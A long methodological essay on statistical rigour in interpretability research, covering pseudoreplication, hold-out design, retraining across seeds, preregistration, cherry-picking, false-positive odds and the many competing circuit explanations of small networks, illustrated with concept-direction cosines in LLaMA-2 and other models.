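More prompts reduce only the noise. Treating them as though they also reduced the accident is pseudoreplication, which Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, defines as analysing related observations as if they were independent. A thousand prompts given to one network are still a sample of one network, just as a thousand measurements on one rat are a sample of one rat. Lazic found pseudoreplication in 12 per cent of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36 per cent.

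The right hold-out therefore depends on the claim:

| What the researcher holds out | What it guards against | What they can then say |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | noise from particular prompts | the pair has this effect in this network, on prompts of this kind |
| Example pairs | odd words in the lists used to estimate the directions | the result doesn't depend on those particular words |
| Concepts | a rule that fits only the concepts that suggested it | the rule extends to other concepts of this kind in this network |
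| Seeds (the same network retrained from other random starting points) | an accident of one training run | networks trained this way tend to have this alignment |
| Models | quirks of one architecture or training text | the alignment is common among the kinds of model tested |

Even a split between prompts can be too weak if both halves share content. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) looked for a mapping between Pythia-410M's activations and the steps of a simple algorithm for handling names. The standard split allowed the same names to appear in training and test prompts, and a very flexible mapping gave a false success on a network with random weights. When the researchers kept the names separate, the mapping no longer worked for that network but still worked perfectly for the trained one.

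Holding out concepts is awkward because different pairs share concepts. If a researcher divides the 351 pairs at random, the same concepts will be on both sides. Dividing the concepts into groups of 14 and 13 avoids this, but it leaves 91 pairs in one group and 78 in the other, and the remaining 182 can't be used because they have a concept in each group. This hold-out also can't test the pair plural and comparative, though it can test a general rule based on that pair, such as that concepts involving "more" are aligned, on concepts that weren't used to form the rule.

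### Retraining the network

To test plural and comparative themselves, the researcher can retrain the network and measure the same cosine again. If the original alignment was an accident, the expected value in the new network is about zero. The pair is now fixed in advance, so a cosine of 0.04 now has a p-value of 0.01, provided that random directions are the right comparison. This test has to exclude the original network, because the researcher used it to choose the pair.

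An alignment can recur across networks for reasons other than meaning. If plural nouns and comparative adjectives are both rarer than their base forms, the two directions may align in every network trained on the same text. The verb-form directions will also be related in every network because they are computed by subtraction. Retraining rules out accidents of training, but the researcher still needs null controls for these explanations.

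Reports of stability across seeds may refer to the seed of the method that finds directions or the seed used to train the network. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) ran such a method five times on each of seven models. The average cosine between matching directions from different runs was 0.66 to 0.77, compared with about 0.05 for random directions. These runs varied only the method's seed, so they show that the method finds similar directions in a given network. In one design, *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) retrains the network ten times for each training objective and compares the 45 pairs of runs. Because the pairs share networks, it estimates the uncertainty by leaving out one network at a time instead of treating the pairs as independent.

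Testing on a different model is stricter, especially if that model comes from another developer. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) found strong similarity in how Qwen models of different sizes organise concepts, but only weak similarity between model families. A result that holds in three sizes of Qwen may therefore not hold in Gemma.

Counting comparisons can also overstate how many models independently support a result. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) tested whether the individual axes of different models' activations match. The alignment score was 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small but appeared in all 12 pairs of models, giving a p-value of 0.0005. However, every pair included Pythia-160M, so if that model is unusual, all 12 results could be too high.

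### Keeping only what a second model reproduces

Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, a November 2026 preprint, build retraining into the selection itself. They study models that make predictions from tables of data, not language models, and look for pairs of inputs that interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Their method, LENS, works as follows:

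1. Divide the data into three parts. Train one model on the first and another of the same kind on the second.
2. For each pair of inputs, tabulate the first model's average predictions over a grid of values, and subtract what each input contributes on its own. What remains is the interaction pattern.
3. Use the third part to measure how much of that pattern the second model reproduces.
4. Keep the pair if the reproduced part is clearly above a minimum strength, after a Benjamini-Yekutieli correction over all pairs.

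LENS was tested on artificial data, where the real interactions were known. The table gives the average share of selected pairs that were false. Without the second model, the method kept every pair whose strength in the first model was above the same minimum.

| Artificial data | Type of model | Without the second model | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 real interactions among 1,225 pairs | decision trees | 51% | 1% |
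| 10 standard test functions | decision trees | 6% | 0% |
| 1 real interaction, with near-copies of its inputs | neural network | 18% | 3% |

When Gao and Sun required a strong interaction for the same pair in both models but didn't compare the patterns, 49 per cent of the selected pairs in the first test were still false. Someone who retrains LLaMA-2 should likewise check that the cosine between plural and comparative keeps the same sign and a similar size, not just that it is far from zero again.

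The minimum strength was also essential, because two models trained by the same algorithm can share faint patterns that the algorithm itself creates. On data with no interactions among 1,225 pairs, the neural networks' patterns matched so closely that, without the main minimum, the method kept 403 pairs on average. However, the minimum also excludes some real interactions. With decision trees, LENS found only 62 per cent of the real interactions in the standard functions, though it found 91 per cent of those that changed predictions by at least 2 per cent of their usual spread. Another limitation is that each model had only a third of the data.

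With decision trees, 67 per cent of the selected pairs were still false when the data included near-copies of the inputs. The trees had spread the real interaction across the original inputs and their copies, and the second set of trees did the same. Gao and Sun point out that these interactions are real in the models, even though they aren't in the process that generated the data. Similarly, if word frequency aligned plural and comparative in every version of LLaMA-2, the alignment would be a stable fact about the networks, but it would still be wrong to call it a shared idea of "more".

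## What does preregistration add?

An inclusion rule, a family of tests or a split between prompts protects a result only if the researcher chose it before seeing that result. Readers can't check this from the finished paper, because a list of 22 concepts looks the same whether the researcher wrote the rule first or tried five rules and kept the one that made plural and comparative stand out. A preregistration is a dated, fixed record of the hypotheses, selection rules and analyses, made before the researcher sees the results. Readers can compare it with the paper.

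### Why readers can't find cherry-picking afterwards

Preregistration is useful because selection often leaves no visible trace in the results. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues found this in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, a January 2026 preprint. Counterfactual explanations tell people how their data would have to differ for a model to reach another decision. In an invented example, a lender tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. She would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender claims to prefer explanations that change as few details as possible, so he should have given her the second explanation. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if the same procedure could have produced one that ranks higher on the provider's own criterion.

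They consider auditors with three levels of access. With full access, the auditor has the code, the models, the random seeds and the ranking criterion. With partial access, some of these are missing, such as the seeds. At the lowest level, the auditor has only the explanations. Even an auditor with full access sees only what the provider discloses, which may leave out runs the provider dropped.

In the experiments, the provider secretly avoided explanations that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. When he claimed to rank explanations by their distance from the person's real data, an auditor with full access could catch him by rerunning the code. When he claimed to rank them by the number of changed details, many explanations tied. None of the first ten cases showed evidence of this avoidance, but eight of the first 100 did. An auditor who drew ten of those 100 at random would miss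 all eight about 42 per cent of the time.

Cherry-picking is harder to detect when the seeds are missing. Hinns and colleagues ran the procedure with 100 seeds, each time with and without the ban on sensitive details, and averaged the results over 500 people. In 25 of the 100 comparisons, the cherry-picked run, which used the ban, changed fewer details and so looked better on this measure than the run without it. They also prove that an auditor cannot detect cherry-picking without some limit on the models and methods the provider might have used.

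The auditor in these experiments compares quality scores. Counting how often the explanations mention sex would probably catch this provider, but only an auditor who already suspected him would think to do so. Most of the experiments use one dataset and one family of methods. None involves concept pairs, but the argument about undisclosed runs still applies to them. A reader who reruns the code for one of the 64 possible heat maps will learn nothing about the other 63. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend constraining the procedure in advance over trying to detect selection later.

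### A registration for the 27 directions

With the LLaMA-2 heat map already public, a registration has to cover a different model. Suppose a researcher notices plural and comparative in LLaMA-2 and wants to test the pair in Llama 3.1 8B, a later Meta model whose vectors also contain 4,096 numbers. A short registration could read:

- **Hypothesis:** the plural and comparative directions have a positive cosine in Llama 3.1 8B. Nobody on the team has computed a cosine between concept directions in this model.
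- **Candidate list:** the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues published, with their word pairs.
- **Exclusions:** word pairs in which either word takes more than one token, concepts with fewer than ten word pairs left, and pairs of concepts that share a pole. We will exclude nothing after computing the cosines.
- **Layer:** we will use the unembedding vectors, so there is no layer to choose. Any result from activations is exploratory.
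- **Measure:** cosine similarity after rescaling the space with the covariance of the whole vocabulary, with a 95 per cent interval from resampling the word pairs.
- **Smallest effect of interest:** a cosine of 0.05.
- **Null control:** 1,000 versions of the plural list, with unrelated nouns of the same frequency in place of the original words.
- **Family of tests:** plural and comparative is the only primary test. The other pairs form one family, which we will correct with the maximum-statistic test. We will report every cosine.

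The registration should also assign a verdict to every possible outcome of the primary test:

| Result for plural and comparative | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Whole interval above 0.05, and the cosine is higher than for at least 95% of the control lists | related |
| Whole interval above 0.05, but more than 5% of the control lists match the cosine | aligned, perhaps because of word frequency |
| Whole interval between −0.05 and 0.05 | unrelated for practical purposes |
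| Whole interval below −0.05 | reversed |
| Any other interval | inconclusive |
| Fewer than ten word pairs left for either concept | undefined |

Under these rules, a cosine of 0.04 with an interval from 0.01 to 0.07 is inconclusive. Without them, the researcher could report a relationship because the interval excludes zero.

The researcher can safely run some checks before registration. Finding out which words are single tokens in the new model doesn't reveal any cosines, so they can do this first and attach the final list of concepts. They can also use LLaMA-2 to estimate the width of the interval. If it is wider than 0.10, it can't fit between −0.05 and 0.05, so the study could never conclude that the concepts are unrelated.

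A study of activations would need a rule for choosing the layer. One option is to split each concept's word pairs in half and use the layer where the two halves give the most similar directions, averaged over all the concepts. That rule doesn't use the cosines between different concepts' directions.

### Three kinds of plane in Gemma

The single-author preprint *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) used a plan like this to study pairs of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. Holonomy is a geometric property, the amount an arrow has rotated after you carry it around a closed loop without turning it. On a flat floor, the arrow finishes pointing the way it started, but on a globe it can come back rotated because the surface is curved.

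Two directions in a network's internal space span a plane. Richards drew a small circle in the plane, tracked how the model transforms the two directions between layers 12 and 13 at successive points on the circle, and measured how far they had rotated after a full circuit. The score is the rotation per unit of enclosed area:

H = |θ| / A

Here θ is the angle of rotation and A is the area. Richards predicted that H would be higher in planes built from features that the model was using at that moment, which would suggest that curvature is concentrated where meaning is. The study compared three kinds of plane:

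- **Active:** the two directions belong to SAE features that are both active. Richards took the pair with the strongest joint activation, skipping pairs that were almost parallel.
- **Mixed:** one feature is active and the other is inactive. Richards drew the inactive one at random.
- **Random:** both directions are random and have nothing to do with SAE features.

Planes also differ in how much of the activation lies within them, which could affect H, so Richards adjusted the activations to give every plane the same amount, at either a low or a high level. The 390 base points were activations at the last token of 64-token Wikipedia passages. Using three kinds of plane and two levels for each point gave 390 × 3 × 2 = 2,340 measurements.

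The registered threshold was a difference of 25 per cent, or 0.223 on a logarithmic scale. Richards would call a prediction corroborated if the whole 95 per cent interval lay above the threshold, falsified if the whole interval lay below it, and inconclusive if the interval included it. A prediction would be undefined if a fair comparison was impossible.

The result was the opposite of the main prediction. Active planes had about 25 per cent less holonomy (H) than mixed ones, with a plausible range of 14 to 36 per cent (log contrast −0.294, interval −0.440 to −0.149). A second hypothesis, that H rises with the amount of activation in the plane, also counted as falsified.

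The plan used a single verdict, "falsified", for effects that were absent, too small or reversed. Richards calls the reduction material, but the interval includes drops smaller than 20 per cent, the size that would mirror the plan's threshold for an increase. The direction of the difference is therefore better established than its size.

The third hypothesis was that H would rise from random to mixed to active planes. Random planes naturally contained so little of the activation that the three types had no level in common, so this hypothesis was undefined. At the low level, the unmatched figures happened to run the other way, with random planes highest and active planes lowest. Without a registered rule, a researcher would have been tempted to present this as a perfect reverse gradient.

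The rule for selecting pairs makes the main result hard to interpret. It never used H, so Richards could not have chosen pairs to suit a claim. But an active plane has two active features, while a mixed plane has one, and the active plane's pair is also the strongest available. The model may respond more smoothly along directions it is using strongly, whatever they mean, and that alone could lower H.

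Richards acknowledges this and proposes comparing the strongest active pair with another active pair to keep the number of active features the same. Another problem is that the loop can distort the two directions as well as rotate them. In an exploratory check, differences in distortion accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in the gap between active and mixed planes. Preregistration makes it less likely that Richards steered the analysis towards this result, but it can't separate explanations that the design confounded.

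### What other registered studies found

Registered predictions often fail. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) studied whether a language model's confidence changes when a user disputes its answer. Tran registered the prediction that the model would express more confidence after misleading persuasion, while a probe of its activations would show no such rise. Expressed confidence fell instead. Tran also predicted that the probe would identify correct answers better than expressed confidence after persuasion, but its advantage was 0.06, with an interval that included zero. Tran reported both failures and labelled the rest of the study exploratory, apart from two replications with new registrations.

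Those replications tested the claim that a model doesn't correct a persistent mistake when nobody gives it the answer. A correction rate of 15 per cent or more would have counted against the claim. Every model's rate was below 15 per cent under the registered scoring method, but one model's rate was exactly 15 per cent under an alternative method. The verdict for that model therefore depended on which method was registered.

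Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, looked for the layers that make language models write a wrong plus or minus sign in mathematics. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the direction to remove and the pass marks, then fixed their predictions for each model before scoring 2,253 new cases. Of 29 registered checks, 23 passed, and they report the six that failed. In Llama 3.3 70B, removing the direction corrected 13 of 14 new errors in one task. In Phi-4, the errors arose just as late in the network, but the same intervention corrected almost none. Because they had registered separate predictions for each model, they could not lower the pass mark for a difficult model after seeing its results.

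Some registered hypotheses never get a proper test. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) examined how models represent numbers on either side of a change in length, such as 9 and 10. Its results supported four hypotheses and went against one. Four others could not be evaluated, mostly because the models' answers were too accurate for the planned analysis. A reader who saw only the four supported hypotheses would not know about the other five.

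*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares representations across models, lists every registered prediction with its outcome. When a clear trend misses its registered threshold, the paper reports the failure and the size of the trend, so readers can see near misses without counting them as successes.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites evidence of a similar pattern in psychology, where preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Less selective reporting would explain this. But researchers who preregister may also be more careful or ask different questions, so the comparison can't show how much preregistration itself contributes.

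### Exploration, pilots and private peeking

Preregistration restricts only the analyses that researchers want to present as tests, so it need not discourage exploration. They can still plot all 351 cosines, follow up anything interesting and publish it as exploratory. Much of the best work in interpretability comes from exploration. Nobody could have registered a prediction about the Golden Gate Bridge feature before finding it, and Tran's main findings were also exploratory.

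In a survey cited by Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) in *Reproducibility*, researchers said that preregistration can add stress and make projects longer, but they still recommended it. The added stress and time are easiest to justify when a paper claims to confirm something. A study that only describes a new method or maps a network for the first time has little to register.

Pilot studies pose a harder problem. Researchers need them to find out whether a method works, but they also reveal likely results. Vaccaro gives the example of someone who tries 15 prompts before registering one. This can be legitimate, but the researcher may have chosen the final prompt because it produced the expected pattern. Vaccaro's template therefore includes questions about how many prompts and models the researcher tried and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. The answers help readers judge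 the claim, but they don't make the p-value valid again.

Richards ran a pilot on base points excluded from the main sample. The pilot turned out to have measured variation at the wrong place in the network, so Richards corrected the plan and froze it again before measuring the main sample. This approach works less well for cosines between concepts. A pilot with half the word pairs in LLaMA-2 would reveal most of the final heat map, because the other half would give similar directions in the same network.

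Researchers can also look at the results privately before they register. Clinical trial data do not exist until patients have received treatment, but anyone can compute the cosines in an interpretability study almost instantly once a developer publishes the weights. Vaccaro makes a similar point about experiments that use language models as participants, where each new version takes seconds and costs pennies. In a simulation with 2,430 reasonable combinations of settings, models appeared to show a strong human-like bias, no bias or the opposite bias, depending on the combination.

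No registry can detect whether a team looked at the results before registering. The sample registration has this weakness because Llama 3.1 8B is already public, so readers have to take the team's word that it has not computed the cosines. It is stricter to register a test on a model that does not exist yet. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes a study by Thomas and colleagues that used the first eligible model released after the plan was registered. A researcher with enough computing power could instead register the plan and then train a new network.

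### When the plan freezes a bad measure

A registered measure can turn out to be useless. In the preprint *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) wanted to tell whether a model had computed a value such as a + b or only kept copies of a and b. The first test checked whether a probe could read a + b more accurately in addition problems and a − b more accurately in subtraction problems.

Merin had also registered a positive control, a case where the model was known to compute the value. The test failed this control because the probe could read even random functions of the two numbers with at least 99 per cent accuracy, and the correct value could not score noticeably higher.

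Merin's replacement measure was how much of the variation in the activations each value explained. Merin fixed the threshold before trying the measure on new controls. It passed two of them and gave no false positives in 420 simulations without a computed value. One planned control was unusable because the model made too many mistakes, and Merin chose a substitute after learning this. That late choice leaves some room for selection, but the paper discloses it, so readers can judge how much.

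A registered failure can be hard to interpret without a positive control. *Before the Choice* (2026) tested whether a probe could read information about an option that a model did not choose. The probe performed near chance on 293 pairs, and the registered verdict was "not met". The information might have been missing, or the probe might have been unable to read it. The plan did not allow the researchers to reuse the locked test data, so they needed a new study to investigate.

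For the 27 directions, a positive control could be a pair related by construction, such as "add" to "adds" and "add" to "adding". If the cosine for that pair came out near zero, the researcher should fix the code before testing plural and comparative. The registration should include this rule, because otherwise the researcher could use a failed control as an excuse to discard an unwelcome result.

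Some errors go undetected by both preregistration and replication. Xu and Chen describe a system that appeared to improve a language model's score. The improvement held up on new data, but an audit later found that the program had been sending the model the correct answers. When they deliberately added faults, replication with the same faulty program reproduced the distortion in 9 of 20 cases, so ruling out such faults requires checking the program itself.

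### Commits, registries and registered reports

The form of the record determines what it can prove:

| Form | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dated commit, a saved version in a system such as git | the exact wording of the plan and later changes to it | the true date, unless an outsider holds a copy |
| Public registry, such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) | a fixed plan with an independent date | whether the researcher had already looked, and whether the plan is good |
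| Registered report | review of the plan before the results, and a journal's commitment to publish whatever they are | whether the researcher had already looked |

A commit in a private repository is weak evidence of timing, because its owner can set the date and rewrite the history. Putting the plan in the finished paper's supplement lets readers compare the plan with the paper, but it doesn't show when the plan was written. The archived release that Richards cites contains both the plan and the measurements, so the archive's date can't show which came first, and readers have to rely on the repository's history.

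Depositing the plan in a public registry before the main run gives independent evidence that the plan came first. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, a study of whether the uncertainty in a model's reasoning predicts wrong answers, Cochran (2026) committed the plan to a public repository and linked an OSF registration to that exact version. The plan included Holm's correction, but the analysis code left it out. Cochran reports the deviation and applied the correction afterwards, which changed none of the verdicts. An earlier version of the paper had applied the correction to a family of 16 tests that did not match the plan. Readers can check the correct family in the public plan.

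A registration doesn't guarantee that researchers will follow it. Xu and Chen registered the last of their four studies on the OSF but didn't save the required fingerprints of their prompts before the replication began. They therefore presented all of that study's results as descriptive, which was stricter than only mentioning the mistake.

Of these forms, only a registered report brings in outside criticism while the researcher can still change the design. A reviewer of the Gemma plan might have noticed that the active planes used the strongest pairs and suggested a comparison with weaker active pairs. However, review takes time, which is a serious drawback when a new model may replace the one in the plan within months. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams noted in 2025 that AI venues did not require preregistration. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, hosted preregistration workshops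 in 2020 and 2021, but such initiatives attracted few submissions compared with the main conferences.

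## How much more credible does a mechanistic claim become?

Suppose the preregistered test on Llama 3.1 8B succeeds, so that the plural and comparative directions have a cosine clearly above 0.05 and fewer than 5 per cent of the frequency-matched control lists produce a cosine that high. Suppose also that adding the plural direction at a middle layer makes "worse" more likely relative to "bad". How much these results should change a reader's mind depends on what the researcher then claims.

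### One result, three claims

| Claim | Pairs the researcher needs | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one pair of concepts in Llama 3.1 8B is aligned | one sound case | a null control, and a correction for the search that found the pair |
| Concepts that involve "more" are usually aligned in Llama 3.1 8B | every such pair, or a random sample | a definition of "involves more" that the researcher fixed in advance |
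| Language models handle plurals and comparatives through a shared idea of "more" | every such pair, or a random sample, in several independently trained models | interventions that separate the shared idea from rival explanations |

A researcher may pick the case that works to show that something exists. For example, models that place the days of the week on a circle disprove the claim that every concept is a single direction, no matter how researchers found them.

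Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that finding a phenomenon inside a network rarely shows that the network depends on it. One of their examples is a well-known neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict text. When other researchers removed the neuron, the network detected sentiment almost as well as before.

A claim about what is typical needs much more evidence, because one success that the researcher picked is compatible with almost any success rate. If nine of ten randomly drawn pairs are aligned, and no two pairs share a concept, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 55 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. That result applies only to the list the researcher drew from.

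Only the claim about language models in general, of the three, describes a mechanism, and it should predict something that its rivals don't. Leavitt and Morcos show how to make such a prediction by rewriting a vague hypothesis, that neurons selective for particular features are "the foundation" of a network's function. Their final version predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. They also state which result would favour the rival view that features are spread across many neurons. A comparable prediction for the running example is that removing the part the two directions share will damage both plurals and comparatives, and that removing a direction for word frequency will do less damage.

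### What selection does to the odds

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) shows how to estimate what fraction of positive results are true. The estimate depends on the fraction of tested hypotheses that are true, the power of the tests and the significance threshold.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 5 per cent are true, with a power of 0.8 and a significance threshold of 0.05. On average, they detect 40 of the 50 true hypotheses and get 47.5 false positives from the 950 false ones. About 46 per cent of the positive results (40 of 87.5) are therefore true.

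Now suppose they test each hypothesis in 20 ways, for example with different layers and measures, and report the best result as if it were the only test. A false hypothesis then has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64, chance of producing at least one significant result, which gives 609 false positives. Even if the extra tests raise the power to 1, so that all 50 true hypotheses pass, only about 8 per cent of the positive results are true.

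The same calculation in terms of odds shows how much each result is worth:

odds after the result = odds before × (power / false positive rate)

A positive result from a single test chosen in advance multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.8/0.05 = 16. The best of 20 looks multiplies them by only 1/0.64, or about 1.6, which is weak evidence. Correcting for the 20 looks brings the false positive rate back to about 0.05, and the factor returns to 16 if the power is still 0.8. If the selected result then passes a test on data that wasn't used to select it, the odds are multiplied by another 16.

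| Share of hypotheses that are true | True positives after one test | After the best of 20 looks | After the best of 20 looks and one fresh test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 2% | 20% |
| 5% | 46% | 8% | 57% |
| 50% | 94% | 61% | 96% |

The safeguards therefore matter most for surprising claims. If half of the tested hypotheses are true, most positive results will be true even with careless selection. But when a study searches through 351 pairs, nobody had much reason to believe any one of the hypotheses beforehand, so the upper rows are probably more realistic.

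These figures rest on several assumptions:

- **The share of true hypotheses is a guess.** Nobody has measured it for interpretability.
- **The 20 looks are independent.** Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, so 20 layers would produce fewer false positives than 20 unrelated tests.
- **Every hypothesis is simply true or false.** *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* examines this assumption. It fits cosines badly, since almost no two directions are exactly perpendicular. A smallest effect of interest, such as 0.05, makes the question closer to yes or no.
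- **Nothing else is wrong with the study**, such as a faulty control or program.

The calculation also gives a p-value of 0.049 the same weight as one of 0.00001. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) object that Ioannidis's model greatly understates how much evidence a study can provide, which makes his argument partly circular. But they agree with him that more published claims are false than many people suspect.

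Genetics gives some idea of what happens when researchers search a long list without these safeguards. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently.

### 45,543 explanations of one small network

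In all these calculations, a "true" hypothesis is only the claim the researcher tested, for example that the cosine is larger than chance would produce. Several mechanisms could still explain such a cosine. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence would determine a single value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of a network's behaviour meets the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability.

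They used networks small enough to check the candidates one by one. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, trained to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1. One algorithm for XOR computes "A or B" and "not both", then checks that both are true. Another computes "A without B" and "B without A", then checks whether either is true. The two algorithms have different intermediate steps, so one might expect a careful study to show which one the network uses.

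Méloux and colleagues searched in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They listed every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and kept it if it made no errors. For each circuit they kept, they went through the layers and listed every logic gate that was consistent with each neuron's activations.
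- **Algorithm first.** They took the two algorithms above and tried to match each intermediate step to every possible group of neurons. To test a match, they changed the step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the two outputs agreed. They kept a match only if the outputs always agreed.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total. The algorithm-first search found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations contradict one another about what the network computes or where.

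The problem got worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. These counts are lower bounds, because the researchers skipped the largest circuits to keep the search manageable.

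There are so many explanations partly because the criteria are permissive. A circuit counts as perfect if it gives the right answers on its own, even if the intact network relies on other parts. XOR is also a trivial task that leaves most of the network unused. When the researchers trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though the decline stopped at about four gates. A large language model uses its neurons for far more tasks, so the counts from these toy networks don't carry over to it.

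Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with the toy network that copies its input to two parts, A and B. The explanations based on A and B are symmetric, so no rule about simplicity could favour either.

Evidence from real language models is newer and comes mostly from preprints. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the problem persists in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in three model families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Researchers can therefore measure ambiguity case by case,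 and it may be mild for some behaviours.

Concept directions have the same problem. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) covers two models and five traits, and finds that many geometrically different vectors steer a model in the same way. Suppose the plural direction has a cosine of 0.04 with the comparative direction, and that adding a perpendicular vector of equal length to the plural direction doesn't change its steering effect. If the added vector has a cosine of −0.04 with the comparative direction, the sum has a cosine of zero, although it steers as well as the original.

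### Two sets of heads in Mamba-2

In the preprint *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) show how easily a researcher can mistake one location for the only one. They studied Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design that most language models use. A Mamba model keeps a compressed running memory of the text, and gates control how strongly each token writes to it. In Mamba-2, each gate controls a group of channels called a head. Some gates respond unusually strongly to boundary tokens, such as the marker for the start of a text.

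The obvious way to find the heads that handle the start of a text is to pick those whose gates respond to it. Jiang and Zhang picked 254 heads this way in a model with 2.7 billion parameters. They then picked 254 heads by highest activation instead. Only 13 heads were in both sets.

They switched off each set of heads and measured, in nats, how much worse the model's predictions became compared with switching off the same number of random heads. An extra loss of one nat means the probability of the correct token falls, on average, to about 37 per cent of what it was.

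| Heads switched off | Extra loss just after the start of a text | Extra loss when predicting a new line |
|---|---|---|
| All 254 from the gate rule | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| All 254 from the activation rule | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Gate rule, without the 13 shared heads | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Activation rule, without the 13 shared heads | −0.16 | 1.68 |

A researcher who had tried only the gate rule would have had strong causal evidence for the 254 heads it selected, and might have called them "the circuit". But the activation rule would have selected an almost entirely different set of heads with at least as large an effect.

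However, this doesn't show that the model has two independent mechanisms. Just after the start of a text, the effect of the activation rule's heads came from the 13 shared ones. In a smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model, only the activation rule's heads still had an effect without the shared ones. Both sets had an effect without the shared heads in just one of the four combinations of model and task. A single mechanism larger than either set would also fit the results, since damage to any essential part would break it.

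The gate signal used to select the heads also explained little of what they do. Interfering with it changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, whereas silencing the same heads changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats.

Jiang and Zhang had preregistered their grid of interventions, but a plan with only one way of finding heads can't reveal a second set. They suggest repeating the search with a different kind of rule, then switching off the heads that only one rule found. This took them two extra runs. The ambiguity did not appear in the first version of Mamba or in four Pythia models, so it may be specific to designs in which many channels share a gate.

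### Why a fair sample of pairs leaves the ambiguity in place

A random sample protects against the risk that the tested pairs differ from the rest, but it doesn't help researchers choose between two explanations that predict the same result for every pair.

To compare two explanations, a researcher multiplies their prior odds by the ratio of the result's probability under one to its probability under the other. If a shared idea of "more" and a shared dependence on word frequency make the same positive cosines equally probable, that ratio is 1 for every pair, and the odds are unchanged after 205 pairs. If a reader is 96 per cent sure that an alignment is real, and four equally plausible mechanisms would each produce it, each mechanism has a probability of only 24 per cent.

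The odds change only when the researcher runs a test for which the explanations predict different results. For plural and comparative, comparing them with frequency-matched words is such a test. A complete list of pairs can help because it is more likely to include informative cases, such as two concepts that both involve "more" but whose words are all equally common. A researcher who picked only the brightest squares in the heat map might miss these cases.

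### Which evidence supports which words

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a position paper, sort evidence into three levels that they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Level | What the researcher does | What they can then say |
|---|---|---|
| Association | trains a probe to predict refusals from the activations | refusal is readable from this layer |
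| Intervention | changes the activations and counts the refusals | changes here affect refusal on prompts like these |
| Counterfactual | works out what would have happened on one particular prompt | a different activation would have made the model refuse this prompt |

A claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism is stronger than any of these statements, because the researcher would also have to rule out other parts of the network that could produce the same behaviour.

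Joshi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to steering. A vector that reliably makes a model more polite gives the researcher a way to control politeness. To claim that the model represents politeness with that vector, the researcher needs more evidence, for example that the vector works on other kinds of text and doesn't affect other concepts. The name of a direction also depends on the examples used to find it. If the honest examples were all more formal than the dishonest ones, "honesty" and "formality" would fit the direction equally well, and the researcher would need a second set of examples in which honesty and formality vary independently.

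Their view of counterfactual claims is open to question. They argue that such claims need a model of what stays fixed when one activation changes, which ordinary patching doesn't provide. This is a serious obstacle in medicine, where nobody can give the same patient both the drug and the placebo. But a researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt, with and without the change, and observe the effect directly. This can't settle whether another component would have worked just as well, the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found.

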